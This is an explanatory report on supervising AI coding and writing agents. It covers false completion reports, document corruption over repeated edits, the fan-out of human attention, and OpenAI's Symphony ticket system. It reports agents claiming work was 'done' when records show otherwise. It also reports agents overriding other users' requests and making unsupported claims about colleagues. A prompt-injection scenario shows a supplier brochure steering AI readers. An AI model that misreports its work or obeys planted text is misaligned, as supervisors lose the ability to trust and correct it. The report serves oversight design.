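An agent's admission that work is unfinished seems to be more reliable than a claim that it is complete. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested coding agents on building and improving other agents, identified nine final reports that the record didn't support. In all nine, the agent claimed to have completed the task. None of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a supervisor short of time should check tasks marked "done" before those marked "open".

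The usual remedy is to let an agent mark a task as done only after a test has passed, but the test has to cover what the supervisor asked for. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the code and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong branch, so the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed. In that study, 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the work had achieved.

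For the safety manual, the harness could set the status itself. An item such as "Check all figures against their sources" would stay open until a script confirmed from the log that the agent had successfully read every source document. Smyth and colleagues measured coverage from agents' tool calls in much the same way. A closed item would show that the agent had opened each source, but not that it had compared the figures correctly.

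### Changes nobody asked for

An agent can make every edit the supervisor requests and still damage the document, because each time it rewrites a passage, it may also change something it wasn't asked to change. In the next session, the agent sees only the altered version unless it compares that version with an older one.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this with edits that can be undone. In one of them, the model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then a fresh session merges them back in order of date. A perfect model would restore the original. The researchers ran ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits, on documents from 52 fields of work. They scored how much of each document's content survived, ignoring differences in layout. The three best models and an older one scored:

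| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The 19 models lost about half on average. About 80% of the loss came from individual round trips that lowered the score by ten points or more, while other round trips left the document almost unchanged. A supervisor who checked only a few edits could easily miss a damaging one. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which might at least make a document noticeably shorter, whereas the best models mostly altered it.

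Results were worse for longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens but only 59.9% of those of about 10,000. The safety manual would be about four times as long as the 10,000-token documents.

These figures are not a forecast for the manual, because few supervisors would ask for 20 complete reorganisations with no checks in between. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls the benchmark a stress test and says commercial products can reduce the losses with checks and specialised tools. Python files lost less than 1% on average. GPT-5.4 preserved far more than GPT-4o, which was released 16 months earlier, so models newer than those tested may well do better.

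When the researchers gave four GPT models basic tools, the models' scores fell by an average of six points. But the tools could only read files, write files and run code, and the models often rewrote whole files. *DocOps* (2026), which tested agents on 210 tasks with files in their native formats, also found that performance fell substantially when agents had to keep track of a document over more steps. Common failures included damage to the document's structure.

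A safer method is to replace only the passage that needs to change, but the edit can still land in the wrong place. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) compared ways of specifying where an edit should go, using 640 edits to real Python files. If the agent quotes the existing text, the edit fails with an error when that text isn't there. If the agent gives line numbers instead, and the lines have moved, the edit may overwrite something else without warning. When the software accepted approximate matches to the quoted text, only 2.3% of single changes went wrong silently, but 39% of edits with several parts did.

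The supervisor can also limit which parts of a document an edit may change. *RevGuard* (2026) treats each edit as a transaction tied to a particular version of the document and an authorised scope, which also guards against overwriting a colleague's work. If the agent were asked to reword chapter 6, a simple script could reject any commit that changed another chapter. The script wouldn't catch a wrong number within chapter 6, so the supervisor would still need to read that chapter's diff.

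### Untrusted text that becomes an instruction

Agents read web pages, emails and documents from strangers, and any of these may include text written to influence an AI agent. When the agent first reads this text, it is tool output, which models learn to rank below instructions. If the agent copies the text into its notes or a standing instruction file, the next session may receive it as an instruction from the supervisor's own project, with no sign of where it came from.

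Suppose a supplier's brochure tells AI readers to prefer the supplier's figures to all others, and an agent summarises it in its notes as "Use the supplier's figures". The agent could make the same mistake with ordinary advertising copy, even if nobody intended any harm.

Xu and Wu's experiment is only indirect evidence of the risk, because it used outdated instructions rather than hostile ones. Agents still followed the file in 90.1% of choices, even though all the surrounding code contradicted it. They would be less likely to reject a false instruction about something they couldn't check.

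Some products limit which files can carry this authority. *Harness Engineering: Anatomy, Architecture, and Evolution of Coding Agents* (2026) compares the source code of 11 systems and describes two approaches. Google's Gemini CLI checks whether the user trusts a folder before loading its instruction files. The agent Hermes scans every instruction file for suspicious patterns and blocks the whole file if it finds one. The paper doesn't report how often these controls fail. The folder check would not help if the agent itself had saved the bad line in a trusted folder, and a scanner would not flag a line as ordinary as "Use the supplier's figures."

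A sensible design therefore keeps notes on outside material separate from standing instructions, records the source beside each note, and requires a person to approve any change to the instructions before it takes effect. To enforce that approval, the harness has to block the agent from editing the instruction file directly. Standing instructions change rarely, so the supervisor would have few changes to read.

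### Errors that pass through chat

An agent without state files can still work from a wrong record, because the model treats a mistake in a compaction summary as part of the history. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) gives an example from customer support. A customer has returned defective headphones and asked about a refund, but the summary says the customer wants to keep them and receive a replacement. The agent may then open the wrong kind of support ticket.

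Later summaries can then repeat the mistake, a pattern that *KEEPER* (2026) calls "self-consistency bias".

Many chat products also save facts about the user or the work for future conversations, so starting a new chat may not remove an error. Having the right fact in memory doesn't always prevent errors either. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) found that in three memory systems, 61% to 62% of errors occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant information.

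A supervisor can read a state file, correct it and see in Git when the error appeared, whereas a product may not show its compaction summary or let anyone edit it.

### Comparing the remedies

Each of the common remedies would have affected the ten-minute limit differently:

| Remedy | Effect on the wrong limit | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One authoritative place for each fact | One correction reaches every chapter | A mistake there also reaches every chapter |
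| A source and date on each entry | The supervisor can trace the ten to the spreadsheet | Somebody has to check the source |
| Completion tied to a test | The manual stays unfinished while its limits differ from an approved list | The test covers only what somebody thought to include |
| Human approval of changes to standing instructions | The supervisor can reject the ten before another session uses it, if the key figures count as instructions | The supervisor may approve it without looking closely |
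| Scheduled clean-up | A review finds that the chapters disagree | The error can spread between reviews |

Keeping each fact in one place would have helped most, because the supervisor corrected the error but missed the other copies. A short file could hold the limits, and the build script could insert them into chapters 4, 7 and 9, so the chapters would contain no separate numbers for an agent to change.

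Some software teams already have one agent instruction file defer to another. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) found 1,540 repositories where CLAUDE.md defers to AGENTS.md and 182 where AGENTS.md defers to CLAUDE.md. Since September 2026, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md when a project has no CLAUDE.md, so some teams no longer need both files.

The drawback is that a single wrong value would make all three chapters agree with one another, so nobody would notice a contradiction. The file of limits therefore needs more protection than an ordinary chapter. Each entry should name its source and the date on which somebody last checked it, and only the supervisor should be able to approve a change:

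```
F1  Evacuation limit, main building: 8 minutes
    Source: supervisor's decision, day 2
    Last checked: day 2
    Used in: chapters 4, 7 and 9
```

If the limit turns out to be wrong, the supervisor can use the last line to see which chapters to check, including for sentences that depend on the number without repeating it, such as "everyone should be able to leave before the second alarm".

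The date on an entry shows how old it is, but not whether it is still true. Churchill recommends treating a saved note as a lead and confirming that any file or number it mentions still exists before acting on it. These checks add work to every session, so it makes sense to limit them to the facts that would do the most harm if wrong and leave the rest for a scheduled review.

Churchill also advises removing outdated entries on a schedule, because a large store returns loosely relevant notes alongside the important ones. An agent can do much of this work, as one does for Lopopolo's team, but it should compare entries with their original sources instead of with one another. In the safety manual, an agent that compared only the copies would find three tens and one eight, and might wrongly change the eight to a ten. The agent should also propose its changes as a diff, so that the supervisor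 can reject an error like this.

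## Handing over work and the limits of human attention

Reading diffs, approving changes and checking old entries take the supervisor's time, and someone with several agents has to divide that time among them. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded with what the researchers call "meta-work", such as building tools that show what the agents are doing.

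### What it costs to hand over a job

Suppose the main building's assembly point moves from the south car park to the north one, and the supervisor asks an agent to update the safety manual. With invented times, the handover might cost the supervisor 40 minutes:

| Cost | What the supervisor does | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | Explains which assembly point moved and what must stay the same | 10 |
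| Answering questions | Confirms that the site maps need changing too | 2 |
| Steering | Stops the agent from redrawing a map that only needs a new label | 4 |
| Reviewing | Reads the changed pages | 14 |
| Redoing | Sends back a missed page and checks it again | 10 |

Someone who knows the manual could search for "south car park" and correct all nine mentions in half an hour, so delegating this job would waste ten minutes.

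Delegation is more worthwhile for larger jobs because some of the supervisor's work barely grows with the size of the job. Writing "use the April figures in chapters 5 to 9" takes no longer than writing the same instruction for chapter 5 alone. Review time does grow, since five revised chapters take about five times as long to read as one. A supervisor can also spend longer on the specification to avoid questions and corrections later.

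### The fan-out estimate

More than twenty years ago, robotics researchers were asking how many machines one person can run. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich called this number the "fan-out".

Their estimate uses two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person stops paying attention to it. Interaction effort is roughly how long the person needs to get it going again, including time spent thinking. If a robot needs attention for a time I and can then do without it for a time N, it takes up I / (I + N) of the person's time. The fan-out is one divided by that fraction:

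fan-out = (I + N) / I = N / I + 1

The "plus one" is the robot that the person is dealing with while the others work.

If an AI agent needs a four-minute visit from its supervisor after every 12 minutes of working alone, each cycle lasts 16 minutes and the agent takes up a quarter of the supervisor's time, so the supervisor can manage four such agents. If a visit takes ten minutes but the agent then works alone for 110, it takes up one-twelfth of the supervisor's time, and the supervisor can manage 12.

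Longer instructions help in that example because they let the agent work alone for much longer, but they don't always help. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that took its orders in formal logic. It might run unattended for a long time, but writing the orders could take so much effort that the person ended up worse off. Similarly, a supervisor who spent 30 minutes writing a specification that kept an agent busy for an hour could manage only three agents.

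A high fan-out isn't always useful. A slower robot takes longer to reach the point where it needs help, which raises its neglect time without getting anything done sooner. The same would be true of an agent that took twice as long over each chapter.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) used neglect times to work out the largest number of robots one person could manage and to predict how well a team would perform. But neglect time is hard to measure. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) first tried giving each simulated search robot a random starting point and goal, and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. People actually left the robots alone for much less time, because they redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end and gave it shorter trips when they didn't trust it to get round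 obstacles.

For AI agents, running time can also be misleading because an agent may keep running when it needs help. Olsen and Wood's simplest robot stopped when it met an obstacle, so a person could see that it needed help. The agent that couldn't open the stair survey had needed help since 19:03, but it ran unattended all evening and reported success.

### What the estimate leaves out

The basic formula assumes that a visit takes the same time however many agents there are. Olsen and Wood divided a visit into four parts: looking over all the robots to decide which one needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. They expected the first two to take longer as the number of robots grew. If recalling an agent's job adds two minutes to every visit, the fan-out in the first example falls from four to three. In the second example, where visits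 are rarer, it falls from 12 to 10.

The formula also assumes that agents need attention one at a time. If four agents finish at once and each review takes four minutes, the last agent waits 12 minutes. A supervisor who is running as many agents as the formula allows has no spare time, so a single 20-minute review holds up every other agent. Later researchers added waiting and switching to the model. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), which Goodrich co-wrote, presents a new version and says it is more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time.

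Some jobs can't use many agents. Olsen and Goodrich called this task saturation, and gave the example of a search with two targets, where a third robot has nothing to find. Similarly, a fourth agent would have little to do on a manual with three chapters left to revise. Olsen and Wood add that extra robots can make results worse if they still need attention.

The estimate also doesn't measure how carefully the supervisor checks the work. Cutting each visit in the first example from four minutes to two raises the fan-out from four to seven, whether the supervisor saved the time by using a better interface or by not reading the diff.

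### Symphony: one agent per ticket

*An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes how engineers at OpenAI reached this limit. The engineers, from the team whose all-Codex repository Lopopolo described, each ran several Codex sessions at once, handing out work, checking the results and correcting agents that went astray. Most could comfortably manage three to five sessions. Beyond that, they forgot which session was doing what and had to debug long jobs that had stalled halfway.

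By the fan-out estimate, a limit of three to five sessions would mean that each agent needed attention between a fifth and a third of the time. That limit comes from the engineers' experience, not an experiment. By October 2026, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four simultaneous agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use agents, says its count of simultaneous agents includes subagents, which other agents start. The figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people had become able to supervise more sessions.

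The team's solution was Symphony, a specification OpenAI released in April 2026 for a program that starts agents from an issue tracker. An issue tracker is a shared list of tasks, called tickets, each with a status. OpenAI used Linear. An engineer who wants something done writes a ticket instead of opening a session.

With the default settings, Symphony checks the tracker every 30 seconds. It first reviews the agents already running. If somebody has closed an agent's ticket or moved it out of the active statuses, Symphony stops the agent. If an agent has shown no activity for five minutes, Symphony ends the run and schedules another attempt. It then fetches the open tickets, sorts them by priority and age, and starts an agent on each one until ten are running. It also keeps a list of claimed tickets so that two agents don't start on the same one.

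Each ticket has its own folder, called a workspace, and the agent runs only inside it. The folder survives a crash, so the next agent finds the partly finished files. After a failed attempt, Symphony waits ten seconds before trying again, and doubles the wait after each further failure, up to five minutes. If Symphony itself crashes, it can work out what to do from the tracker and the folders.

Symphony doesn't start a new ticket until every ticket that blocks it has reached a final status. The OpenAI team marked an upgrade of React as blocked by a move to Vite, a tool for building web applications, and the agents began the upgrade only after the move was complete. By default, though, "Cancelled" and "Duplicate" also count as final statuses. If the ticket for building the manual's PDF depends on one for checking the evacuation limits, and somebody cancels the second ticket, Symphony will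 start the build anyway.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says human attention is the bottleneck* lists four main statuses, which divide the work between people and agents:

| Status | What happens |
|---|---|
| Todo | Symphony starts an agent once no unfinished ticket blocks this one |
| In Progress | The agent works in the ticket's folder |
| Review | A person examines the result |
| Merging | The system watches the automated checks, resolves conflicts with other changes and retries unreliable tests |

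Symphony reads the tracker, but the agents usually update it, moving a ticket to review when they consider the work ready. That status is therefore only as reliable as "done" in a state file, and the supervisor needs other evidence. At OpenAI, for example, product managers and designers who file a feature request get back a package that includes a video of the feature working in the real product.

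Symphony's specification doesn't prescribe approval prompts or a sandbox, so a team that adopts it must decide what agents may do without permission.

### What the engineers gained and lost

Tickets let the team hand over larger pieces of work. An engineer can ask an agent to study the code and write a plan. Once the engineer approves the plan, the agent breaks it into a tree of tickets with dependencies. Agents also file tickets for problems they notice outside their own task, which people can assess later. One engineer made three significant changes from a phone in a cabin with poor wifi.

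In exchange, the engineers could no longer guide an agent during a run, and some results were completely wrong. The team improved its tests, documentation and instructions so that later attempts would succeed, instead of repairing each result by hand. A supervisor can still stop an agent by changing its ticket's status, but Symphony may take 30 seconds to detect the change. In Claude Code, pressing a key stops the agent at once.

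The engineers kept ambiguous problems, and work that needs strong judgment, in interactive sessions, where they could clarify the aim as they went. But they also found that tickets made ambiguous work easier to start, because they could file one, see what the agent produced and throw it away. Both findings can hold if the two kinds of work have different purposes. A vague ticket is fine for exploring an idea that the team can drop, but it is a poor way to request something that has to be right by a deadline, such as a new evacuation procedure due on Friday.

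The team also learned to give agents objectives and tools instead of a fixed sequence of steps. In early versions, the team asked Codex only to implement each task, but Codex could also open several pull requests, read the reviewers' comments and address them.

OpenAI doesn't plan to maintain Symphony as a product. According to The Decoder, other developers have already adapted it, including for Claude Code with GitHub's issue tracker.

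### Six times as many pull requests

On some teams at OpenAI, the number of merged pull requests rose by 500% in the first three weeks. With that increase, a team that used to merge ten a week would merge 60. At 20 minutes per review, its weekly reviewing time would grow from 3 hours 20 minutes to 20 hours.

Symphony cuts the time people spend steering and switching between sessions, but it doesn't limit the queue for review. Its cap of ten applies only to running agents. When an agent hands a ticket over for review, its run ends and Symphony can start another. If ten agents each finished a ticket every 90 minutes, and each ticket took 15 minutes to review, they would create 100 minutes of reviewing every hour. One full-time reviewer could keep up with six agents. A team could lower the cap to match, or let agents do some of the reviewing, as Lopopolo's team does.

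The increase doesn't show how much more useful work the teams did, because pull requests vary greatly in size and importance. Nine pull requests that each change "south car park" to "north car park" count for nine times as much as one that corrects a dangerous evacuation route. A mistake and its repair count as two. An investigation that persuades a team not to build something produces no pull request, so it isn't counted, although Symphony handles tickets like that too.

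Kotliarskyi and colleagues themselves call pull requests and sessions "a means to an end". They also say that because each change now takes an engineer little effort, the team tries more speculative ones and keeps those that look promising. That alone could raise the count. Some of these changes may be valuable, while others may be ones that nobody would have thought worth making before. The engineers give no figures for faults, reversals or hours of review, and they don't say how the remaining teams did. In its September report, OpenAI similarly cautions that the amount of code its researchers produce is easy to measure but has an uncertain relationship to research progress.

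### What failed attempts cost

Success rates are more useful to a supervisor than counts of merged changes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up with the same main title as the September report, estimated how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates in the middle column below. The last column is one divided by the success rate, which is the average number of attempts needed for a success if every attempt has the same chance and doesn't depend on earlier ones:

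| Task | Success without help | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work, March | 23% | 4.3 |
| Two to four hours, October | 46% | 2.2 |
| Four to eight hours, March | 13% | 7.7 |
| Four to eight hours, October | 35% | 2.9 |
| Monitoring training runs, August to October | 79% | 1.3 |
| Writing code to run and serve models, August to October | 25% | 4.0 |

If a person reviews every attempt, a two-to-four-hour task in October would therefore need about 2.2 reviews per success. Suppose the specification takes 20 minutes, each review takes 15, and explaining what went wrong after a failure takes ten. The supervisor then spends about 64 minutes to get one success:

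20 + (2.17 × 15) + (1.17 × 10) ≈ 64

That is worthwhile for a task that would take three hours by hand, but the time saving would disappear if each review took 68 minutes. Reviewing an analysis can easily take that long if all its sources and assumptions need checking.

Real attempts aren't independent. A second attempt should go better if the supervisor has explained what was wrong with the first. But a failure also suggests that the task is one of the harder ones. If agents succeeded 80% of the time on half the tasks and 12% of the time on the other half, the average success rate would still be 46%, but finishing each task would take an average of 4.8 attempts. After two failures, it may be quicker to steer the agent through the task or do it by hand.

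Steering is common on longer jobs. According to the September report, in the previous six months more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one intervention. The October rates count only tasks that agents completed without such help, so a supervisor willing to step in could get more tasks completed.

The estimates have other limits. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The company updated its method for the November comparison. It also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so choosing tasks better could explain part of the rise since March.

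The figure of 2.2 reviews also depends on the reviewer recognising every failure. In the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people using a checklist caught 65% of wrong answers and accepted all the right ones. At those rates, a reviewer who received 100 attempts from the October agents would accept the 46 good ones and about 19 of the 54 bad ones, so roughly 29% of the accepted work would be wrong. This is only an illustration, because the two sets of figures come from different tasks and models, but it shows why careful review matters more when the success rate is low.

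Some mistakes are found only after publication. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI.

### A message, a ticket or a comment

The supervisor could hand over the change of assembly point in any of the three interfaces. In a chat, one sentence is enough to start: "The main building's assembly point has moved to the north car park, so please update the manual." In a document, the supervisor could highlight "south car park" in chapter 4 and type "now the north car park". A good ticket takes longer to write:

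```
Move the main building's assembly point

The assembly point is now the north car park, not the south one. Every mention in the text and both site maps needs to change, but the workshop's assembly point and all evacuation limits must stay the same.

Blocked by:  Chapters 5-9: use the April figures
Finished when:
  - no page sends people from the main building to the south car park
  - the PDF builds without errors
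For review:  list every page you changed
```

The times below are invented, but the other differences follow from how each interface works:

| | Chat message | Ticket | Comment on a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write | 30 seconds | 8 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Likely question | Has the workshop's assembly point moved too? | Few, if the ticket is right | Should other passages change? |
| If nobody can answer | The agent waits or guesses | The agent can usually carry on | The agent may change only this passage |
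| What to check | The whole manual, unless a diff is available | The listed pages and the finishing conditions | The passage, then any others that mention the car park |

A comment takes the least effort when the correction is in one place, because the agent can see what it refers to and the supervisor can see the result. It is less suitable here, because the comment is in chapter 4 and the other eight mentions may be elsewhere.

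The ticket takes the longest to write, but its conditions also serve as a checklist for the review. A ticket makes sense when the agent will work unattended, when the job has to wait for another one, or when several agents are looking for work. The eight minutes of writing are also easier to justify if the supervisor can reuse the ticket, for example for a monthly update of the figures.

Chat is the easiest way to begin when the supervisor doesn't yet know what the job involves. The supervisor can then ask the agent to draft a ticket from the conversation, and can correct that draft before giving it to a new session. Reading a draft usually takes less time than writing one, but the supervisor may not notice a missing condition because nothing in the draft would point to it.

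These comparisons are inferred from the designs, not measured. The negotiation experiment by Ma and colleagues compared chat with a structured document, but its participants were preparing for a meeting, not handing work over. OpenAI's engineers also improved their tests and documentation when they moved from chat sessions to tickets, so their experience can't show how much the tickets contributed.

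### One agent each or one for the group

When several people share a job, each of them can have an agent, and products increasingly work this way. DoorDash, a food delivery company, offers a tool that lets several people's agents add to one group order, and OpenAI's Dots give each person an agent in a space shared with teammates.

In *Worse Together*, a November 2026 study by Paliskara and colleagues, groups did worse with separate agents than with one shared agent. The separate agents, which ran on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, stalled as teams grew, overrode other users' requests and made unsupported claims about other people. How often they did so varied considerably with the model and the setting.

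The supervisor, the fire officer and the head of the workshop might each send an agent to revise chapter 4 of the safety manual. The supervisor's agent could then wrongly report that the fire officer has agreed to a ten-minute limit. The supervisor would have to ask the fire officer directly to find out, which takes time that the agents were meant to save. Fan-out doesn't include this time because it covers one person and the machines that person controls.

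A single agent has an advantage here because it can receive all three people's requests directly rather than through other agents. If the fire officer asks for eight minutes and the head of the workshop asks for ten, both requests are in one context window, and the agent can ask the two of them to settle the contradiction.

The users in the experiment were simulated, and real colleagues might notice a false claim sooner or talk to one another. No remedy worked in every case. For a manual that three people own, it is probably safer to start with one shared agent and a written rule about who may change the evacuation limits.
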